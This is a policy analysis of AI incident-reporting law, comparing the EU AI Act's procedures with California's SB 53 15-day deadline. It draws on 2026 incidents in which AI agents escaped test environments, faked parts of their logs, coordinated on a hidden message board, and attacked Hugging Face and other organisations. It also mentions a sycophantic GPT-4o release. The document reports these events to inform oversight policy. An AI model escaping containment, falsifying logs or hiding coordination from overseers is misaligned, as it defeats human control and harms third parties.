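The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get access to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. They can also inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, which would let them test, for example, how the model responds with and without a particular stored note. The Commission can also require the developer to switch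 off logging that would record the evaluators' tests.

The same regulation contains the Commission's fastest remedy. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer broke the AI Act.

The second condition could be hard to meet, because a developer might assess its model properly, report on time and still have a harmful product. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93, which allows it to request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the article sets a looser test for withdrawal or recall, which are more drastic but need only be "necessary and appropriate".

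Developers have a right to respond here too. *Article 94*, a page on the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes a recital that extends the product law's hearing rights to providers of general-purpose models. They would normally have at least 10 working days to respond again, with the same exception for urgent cases. The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, but a fine does little for people whom a model is harming now.

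Full EU enforcement against models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer could have released a model in June 2025 and trained it continually ever since. If all its checkpoints count as versions of one model, the delay might cover a system that barely resembles the original.

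### The limits of California's office

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report a developer files. According to the text from Counsel Stack, the office may then send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section of SB 53 gives the office no power to order a rollback, suspend a model or demand further information, even if it knows on day 15 that the model is still dangerous.

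The police and other agencies that receive California's 24-hour disclosures can evacuate a building or warn a hospital, but they can't repair the fault.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. They recommend giving authorities investigative powers, since officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

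### What no report can reverse

Some harm is irreversible before anyone can report it. A report about a death can help only other people at risk. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can change passwords and the Commission can order the model off the market, but the thief still has a working copy. Recalling the official version could even leave the thief with the only copy in use. Similarly, nobody can recall openly published weights from every computer that has downloaded them.

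A completed cyberattack is only partly reversible. Victims can cancel stolen passwords and rebuild their servers. Hugging Face can't make the information in the four code repositories that were copied secret again, but it can change anything that information would help an intruder attack.

Discrimination is often easier to correct. If a hiring program wrongly rejected 300 applicants in January, the employer may still be able to reconsider them in February. A report on day 15 is therefore most useful for harms that build up slowly and that people can correct later. Article 73 gives developers the full 15 days for many such cases and sets shorter limits for deaths and blackouts, which call for a faster response.

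### How quickly authorities responded in 2026

The agent incidents of summer 2026 are a first test of how fast authorities act. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic also said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

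| Response in 2026 | Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve records | By 4 August | 14 |
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 24 August | 34 |
| California serves a subpoena | End of September | About 70 |
| The AI Office's requests for information become public | 14 October | 85 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 |
| Bloomberg reports that the EU is preparing formal investigations | 4 December | 136 |

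The first response was to secure evidence. Attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, including material on any other accounts its agents had used, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

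California opened a formal investigation into the intrusion the month before issuing its own subpoena, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states. The subpoena became public on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

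The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

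California is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley reports that the state wants the court to prohibit the alleged practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the state wins, the order could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it would come long after the attack that prompted the lawsuit.

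The EU's AI Office began with requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' account, the office sent them because it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

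Unnamed sources cited by Stanciuc said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any EU-based organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests.

None of these steps could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. They don't show how authorities handle a compulsory report, since they followed public announcements and press coverage. But three months after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Office was still asking basic questions, even though the company was well known and the victim was cooperative. A report that reaches the office on day 15 would probably start a similar exchange.

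### Preventing a repeat at the same developer

A report that arrives on day 15 can prevent a repeat of the incident if somebody can still find the cause, the cause is still present in the systems the developer runs, and the developer changes something as a result. Continual changes to those systems make the first two conditions harder to check.

Suppose a hiring assistant rejects applicants who took time off to care for children. An inspector receives the report on day 15 and tests the assistant, which now treats these applicants fairly. An update may have removed the fault. The fault may depend on notes that only one employer's copy has stored. Or the inspector may have been unlucky, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the fault appears in one of every 1,000 answers, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is:

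0.999^1,000 = 37%

The inspector would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. She could be much more certain if she had the system exactly as it was on the day of the incident. That requires several kinds of evidence, which different companies often hold:

| Evidence | Why it matters | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Shows how the model behaved at the time | Developer | The developer deletes old versions |
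| Instructions, tools and permissions | Show what the system had to do and what it could reach | Developer or integrator | Someone edits them without saving the old text |
| Memory | Shows which notes the system had read | Whoever stores the customer's data | The system rewrites a note, or a user deletes it |
| Logs | Show what users asked and what the system did, in order | Developer, integrator or deployer | Software overwrites them to save space |
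| Recent training data and rewards | Help explain why the fault arose | Developer | The developer discards data after using it |

A large developer can afford to keep old checkpoints. If each one takes up a terabyte, saving one every five hours adds up to 72 terabytes in 15 days and 1,752 in a year. Memories and logs take up less space but are harder to keep because they contain customers' private information, so a company has good reasons to delete them quickly when nothing has gone wrong.

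Logs are useful only if the AI system can't change them, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs. A developer can guard against this by copying each record to a place where the agents don't have write permission.

Investigators can't learn everything from even a perfect copy of the system. Arnold and Llerena list questions that early accounts of the Hugging Face case left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. These questions concern the company's decisions, so investigators need its staff and documents to answer them. California's four-item report would include almost none of the answers.

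Some of the answers came later, from OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation. They included the early warnings in May and June, which are probably the most useful facts for preventing a repeat because they show that staff saw a problem and let the tests continue. A developer that updates its model without changing how staff respond to such warnings could have the same kind of incident with a different checkpoint.

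### Rolling back without destroying the evidence

To preserve evidence, Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could obscure the incident's cause. Quickly withdrawing a faulty version could therefore seem to conflict with the law.

The provider has to give notice but doesn't need permission, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, likewise describes the rule in the Commission's draft as a ban on altering the system without informing the authorities. The text doesn't require the provider to wait for a reply, so in an emergency it can save the checkpoint, instructions, memory and logs, send the authority a short message, and roll back minutes later.

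It is unclear whether the rule applies to a rollback. The rule bans certain investigations, and a rollback is a repair. But the same paragraph requires the provider's investigation to include corrective action, so a cautious provider should assume that a rollback is covered.

The wording has a larger gap. A provider that trains its model continually will replace the version involved in the incident within hours, on its normal schedule and without any investigation. The ban also concerns investigations that follow the report, so a provider that discovers an incident on day 1, retrains the model on day 2 and reports on day 15 could argue that it complied, although the original system no longer exists. The Commission could close this gap in its final guidance by telling providers to save a copy of the system as soon as they learn of a possible serious incident.

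The reporting section of California's SB 53 contains no duty to preserve evidence. The attorneys general had to ask OpenAI by letter to preserve it, about three weeks after the attack ended.

A rollback leaves bad notes in place and brings back any faults that the withdrawn version had fixed, which could include a security hole. The developer can also restore an older copy of the notes, but that deletes anything useful the system has learned since.

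Other remedies can work faster than retraining and change less of the system. A developer can take away the tool that an agent misused, add an instruction, or switch the product off while it investigates. xAI switched Grok off when it began publishing extremist posts. Switching a product off harms people who rely on it, but it preserves the faulty system for investigators better than retraining would.

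### Warning other developers and possible victims

A report can protect others who have the same weakness if it describes the weakness well enough to act on and reaches them before the weakness causes harm. Different companies often have the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents escape from tests in the same summer, and many companies build products on the same few models and open-source programs.

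Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A warning about such a flaw is valuable even on day 15 to anyone still running the affected software. Publishing the warning too early would also help attackers, so the company that can fix the software should normally hear first.

European law has several ways to pass on a warning. Under the European Union's product law, a national authority that acts against a product with a serious risk extending beyond its own country must immediately notify the Commission through a rapid exchange system. The notice must identify the product, the risk and the measures taken. Authorities must also pass on a company's voluntary measures, so officials in Poland may learn that a provider has rolled back a dangerous system in Portugal.

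The same law lets authorities order a company to alert users at risk. It also requires the authorities to publish information that users need for their protection, while respecting commercial secrets. Similarly, the Commission may not disclose business secrets from its investigations of general-purpose models. A careful official can usually warn people about a danger without revealing how a model works, but deciding what to leave out takes time, and the company may object.

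Warnings can also reach other countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials might learn this way about an incident that no US state law covers.

California's system has a narrower reach because SB 53 does not list other developers, foreign governments or possible victims as recipients of reports. Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

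The state's anonymised annual summaries will come too late to serve as warnings. They are due each year on 1 January, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so an incident that a developer reports on 5 January 2027 may first appear in the summary for January 2028. Other developers could learn from the summary that a certain kind of failure happens, but not which model to stop using, and by then most would probably have replaced their own models several times.

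Developers may report more openly if reports are confidential and so can't damage their reputation or help a competitor. Confidentiality also keeps detailed accounts of attacks from the public, where they could serve as instructions for further attacks. But the most useful warnings of 2026 were public, such as Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with identifying questions that officials needed to ask. Many of these experts discussed the case on social media and blogs.

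### Informing later rules

Delay matters least for lawmaking. Legislators take months or years to change a law, so a 15-day delay makes little difference to them. They need complete reports on the right kinds of event, in a form that lets officials compare cases.

SB 53 relies heavily on incident reports to provide evidence for later policy. That evidence is supposed to ease a dilemma described in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify* also lists how to triage incident information, or sort the urgent from the routine, among the choices California must make at the start.

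The law's high threshold could exclude the most informative cases. California's office said the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify as a critical safety incident, so the first annual summary may omit the best-documented loss of control so far. If the allegation about more than 80 losses of control is correct, the state learned that number through the attorney general's investigation.

A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how widely a product is used. Ten reports about a product with a billion users and ten about a product with a thousand indicate very different levels of risk, but SB 53 doesn't require reports to include the number of users.

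The four items California requires in a report don't include the model's version or the date of its last update, so officials couldn't tell from them whether a system had changed the day before the incident or had stayed the same for a year. The first report under the Code must at least identify the model involved. If officials had the version and update date for every incident, they could check whether harm tends to follow recent changes and whether some kinds of change are riskier than others.

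## Would shorter deadlines prevent more?

A shorter deadline prevents more harm mainly when people are still in danger and whoever receives the report can protect them, or when the same flaw threatens other companies. In most other cases, a developer would probably prevent more harm by finding a fault one day sooner than by reporting it two weeks sooner. Several studies have found that mandatory disclosure reduces harm, but they didn't test whether faster disclosure reduces it more.

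### Deadlines in older fields

Industries with longer experience of incident reporting use deadlines from 15 minutes to 15 days. The American rows in this table come from long-standing federal regulations. The European rows come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, and from the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity.

| Field | First notice | Later reports |
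|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, US | 15 minutes to state and local officials after declaring an emergency; one hour to the federal regulator | Written report within 60 days |
| Aircraft accidents, US | Immediately | Written report within 10 days |
| Financial firms, EU | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report within a month |
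| Essential services, EU | 24 hours | 72 hours after learning of the incident, then a final report a month later |
| Serious and unexpected drug reactions, US | 15 days | 15 days after any important new information |

A nuclear plant must report an emergency within minutes because officials can then evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors before any radiation reaches them. Operators must also phone in many lesser events within four or eight hours. In 2018 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the regulator to stop requiring these calls, arguing that the inspectors stationed at every plant hear about such events anyway.

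Early notice of an aircraft accident helps investigators reach the wreckage and flight recorders, which the airline must preserve until they arrive. It can also protect passengers on other aircraft. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It could do this because it knew which aircraft shared the design and had the authority to ground them. California's Office of Emergency Services can't suspend an AI model, and the incident reports it receives don't have to identify the model's version.

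In its first warning under NIS2, a company has to report little more than whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. The national response team should answer within 24 hours if possible, and it gives technical help if the company asks, so a company under attack benefits from reporting early. Developers have no similar promise of help under Article 73 or SB 53.

Financial supervisors pass DORA notices to other authorities because trouble at one bank or a shared supplier can spread. But if a firm takes more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major, it has four hours from that decision to send the notice, so under DORA too, a firm that assesses an incident slowly has longer to report it.

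The drug rule sets the same 15-day deadline as California's AI law. It works differently from the other rules because the Food and Drug Administration seldom acts on a single report. It pools reports and looks for patterns, as American health agencies also do with vaccines. Between September 1998 and early July 1999, those agencies received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. On 16 July, the government recommended suspending the vaccine's use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

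The pattern took ten months to appear, so a few days' delay in any one report mattered little. The vaccine also stayed the same throughout, whereas an AI model with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 1,440 versions in that time. Fifteen similar reports about the model might concern 15 different versions, and officials could pool them only if each report identified the version.

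### Does compulsory reporting reduce harm?

The best-known study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), examined American laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. States adopted these laws in different years, so the study could compare states with and without one. Using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

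Later work supports the same conclusion, but no more strongly. In *More Than a Suspect* (2020), Bisogni and Asghari used data from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft.

Other kinds of disclosure have had larger effects. A 2010 US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines not owned by listed companies. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. The records were already public, so the benefit probably came from bringing them to investors' attention.

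Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts before and after a rule that made larger suppliers mail customers a yearly report on water quality. The larger suppliers reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. A yearly report comes too late to stop people from drinking contaminated water, so the rule seems to have worked because suppliers knew their customers would read about any violation.

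These results don't transfer easily to AI. In all four studies, the information reached customers, investors or possible victims, whereas SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential. The studies also compared disclosure with no disclosure, or with less prominent disclosure. Comparing a 24-hour deadline with a 15-day one would require places or companies that differ mainly in their deadline. After 1 January 2027, New York and California will differ in this way, but the largest developers will have to report to both.

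Missing reports may be a bigger problem than late ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting of vaccine reactions is compulsory. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies, mostly of voluntary reporting, found that a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

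### What 14 days would save

Moving the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours saves up to 14 days. The average benefit also depends on how often the developer leaves the fault in place:

harms prevented = harms per day × days saved × chance that nobody stops the fault first

At the rate assumed earlier of 100 harms a day, reporting an incident 14 days sooner would prevent 1,400 harms if the developer does nothing and the authority acts equally fast either way. If developers fix the fault themselves in 95% of cases, the average is 1,400 × 0.05 = 70 harms prevented per incident. Finding the fault one day earlier would prevent about 100, because every later step also happens a day earlier.

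The shorter deadline prevents more than the longer one only if developers fail to act in more than about 7% of cases. Nobody has measured that share. It is probably higher when a developer disputes that its model caused the harm, and such a developer is also likely to argue that the reporting period hasn't started.

### The case for speed, and against it

Some warnings lose their value within days, such as one about the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If each company had privately told an authority as soon as it knew, officials might have seen sooner that the problem affected several companies.

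Early notice also helps preserve evidence, because an official who learns of an incident on the first day can ask for a copy of the system version involved while it probably still exists.

The main burden of a shorter deadline would fall on the people handling the incident. The engineers who can explain it are usually the ones trying to stop it, and lawyers will want time to review a report before it goes to an authority. The preamble to NIS2 addresses this by telling member states not to let reporting divert a company's resources from handling the incident.

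First reports can also be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI's July announcement of its models' role in the Hugging Face attack came weeks before the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found the secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. An official who relied on the July announcement would have thought the event was much simpler.

Authorities could also receive more notices than they can read. Suppose a law required a notice within 24 hours for each of 30,000 minor episodes over four months, a number in line with the tens of thousands that AI companies were examining in September. Authorities would receive 250 notices a day, and at half an hour each, reading them would take about 16 officials working full time, weekends included.

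Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory cyber-incident reports would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits would probably be much larger. The European Commission has moved towards fewer and slower reports in a related field, proposing in November 2025 to extend the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and to let companies report under several laws through one portal.

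Arnold and Llerena want more events reported, but they accept slower reporting for many of them, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. They would keep fast deadlines for a small number of the most severe incidents. If a quick report would interfere with the repair, they suggest a simple notice that an incident has happened, with details to follow once the event is over or when officials ask for them.

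An early, bare notice seems the better option, provided it contains the information that is lost fastest. For a changing system, this is the version involved, the date of its last update, whether it is still in use, and whether the developer has saved a copy. An engineer could supply all four in a few minutes.

### Which part of the delay each alternative shortens

A shorter deadline reduces only the time between linking a harm to a model and reporting it. Other duties would shorten other parts of the delay or limit the harm done in the meantime.

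| Duty | What it shortens or limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice first, details later | Link to first report | Gives no cause |
| Near-miss reports | Can bring a warning before any harm | Could be very numerous |
| Log of changes | Detection to link, and the later search for a cause | Developer keeps the log |
| Release to a few users first | Number of people exposed before detection | Misses rare faults |
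| Tested rollback | Discovery to repair | Leaves bad notes in memory |
| Periodic reports | Detection of slow patterns | Long wait between reports |

In the earlier example of the chatbot that recommended a poisonous mix of cleaning products, a bare notice within 24 hours would have cut the total delay only from 67 days to 53.

Near-miss reports could save much more time. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting out in late May 2026. A report within 15 days would have arrived by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July.

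The length of the deadline would have mattered a great deal for the second warning. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. With a 72-hour deadline, an authority would have heard by 30 June, nine days before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A fast report can therefore be more useful after a near miss than after a completed harm, because the harm can still be prevented. But officials might have agreed with OpenAI's staff that the test could go on.

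California lawmakers amended SB 53 to limit certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to a State Assembly analysis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, as well as reports of other events likely to change what the government knows about the risks.

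Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it after regular reviews, because overly broad criteria in other fields had risked "drowning signal in noise". Their caution was reasonable in 2025, but reviewers can't learn from submitted reports which incidents the criteria exclude, and SB 53's criteria excluded the Hugging Face intrusion.

Aviation collects reports of near misses without treating each one as an emergency. NASA runs a confidential system for the Federal Aviation Administration that receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation staff. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty. AI developers could similarly report minor incidents in monthly batches and serious ones immediately, although someone would have to decide which were serious.

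**A log of changes** would list every new checkpoint, instruction and tool, with dates. The developer would store it, and officials would ask for it only after an incident. In the cleaning products case, the developer could have seen from the log that it had updated the chatbot ten days before the first injury, and then searched the conversations since that update. The log would not have helped Hugging Face identify its intruder, because OpenAI would have held the log.

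A slower rollout limits how many people encounter a fault before anyone recognises it. Suppose a product has 100 million uses a day, a new version harms someone once in a million uses, and the developer notices a pattern only after ten similar harms. If everyone has the new version, ten harms take 2.4 hours. If the developer then needs 14 days to trace them to the model, another 1,400 people are harmed. If only 1% of users have the new version, the first ten harms take ten days, but the 14 days of tracing add only 14 more.

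A small release works only if the developer waits long enough before extending it to everyone. After two days, the developer will probably have seen about two harms and no pattern. A small release also fails when the developer misreads the results, as OpenAI did when its test users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A tested rollback shortens the time between discovering a problem and fixing it. In a Future of Life Institute survey, which relies on self-reported answers, the Chinese developer Z.ai said in 2025 that it could return all its users to an earlier version within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. OpenAI pointed to its rollback of GPT-4o, which took about a day, and to its ability to restrict a model's tools. If a model causes 100 harms a day, 50 more occur during a 12-hour rollback and 100 more during a 24-hour one, so testing rollbacks every year might prevent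 more harm than faster reporting.

**Periodic reports** suit events that matter only in large numbers. Arnold and Llerena favour them for models that companies use internally, and they cite METR's argument that regular reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Periodic reporting would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for looking hard for problems. But an event that happens the day after a quarterly report may go unreported for three months, and a company on Cursor's schedule would produce more than 400 checkpoints in that time.

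Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a developer could be exempt from compulsory incident reporting if it tests its model well enough before release and publishes a summary. This would suit changing systems badly. If the developer keeps training the model, those tests would soon describe an old version, and later versions would lack the compulsory reporting they need as a backstop.

### Attempts to change California's law in 2026

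California's legislature passed a shorter deadline in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

Most proposals in 2026 have concerned which events the law covers and what developers must do before an incident. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements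 throughout development.

Neither change would shorten the 15 days. Monitoring could shorten the earlier parts of the delay, which were longer in OpenAI's case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

Others saw a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared. He argued that the need for extra staff and technology could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. The objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does.

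OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and the changes don't appear to have passed. The legislature did pass AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state framework for AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). As described in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. Illinois goes further and requires frontier developers to undergo outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

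In his 18 September order, Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that these include a "kill switch" to shut a model down, which was also part of the bill he had vetoed. When a model is still doing harm, a power to shut it down would make an incident report more useful than a shorter deadline would, because the state currently has no such power under SB 53.

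At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had written to Newsom that month to support letting courts block AI programs that pose severe risks.

Newsom's administration published its recommendations on 18 November. According to AI Special Session's *Newsom*, they include a standby power to cap the use of AI in AI research if that use creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign page urges the governor to call lawmakers back early and impose the cap at once. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could carry out new AI rules faster. He leaves office in January,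 so any change to SB 53's 15-day deadline will probably fall to his successor and the new legislature.
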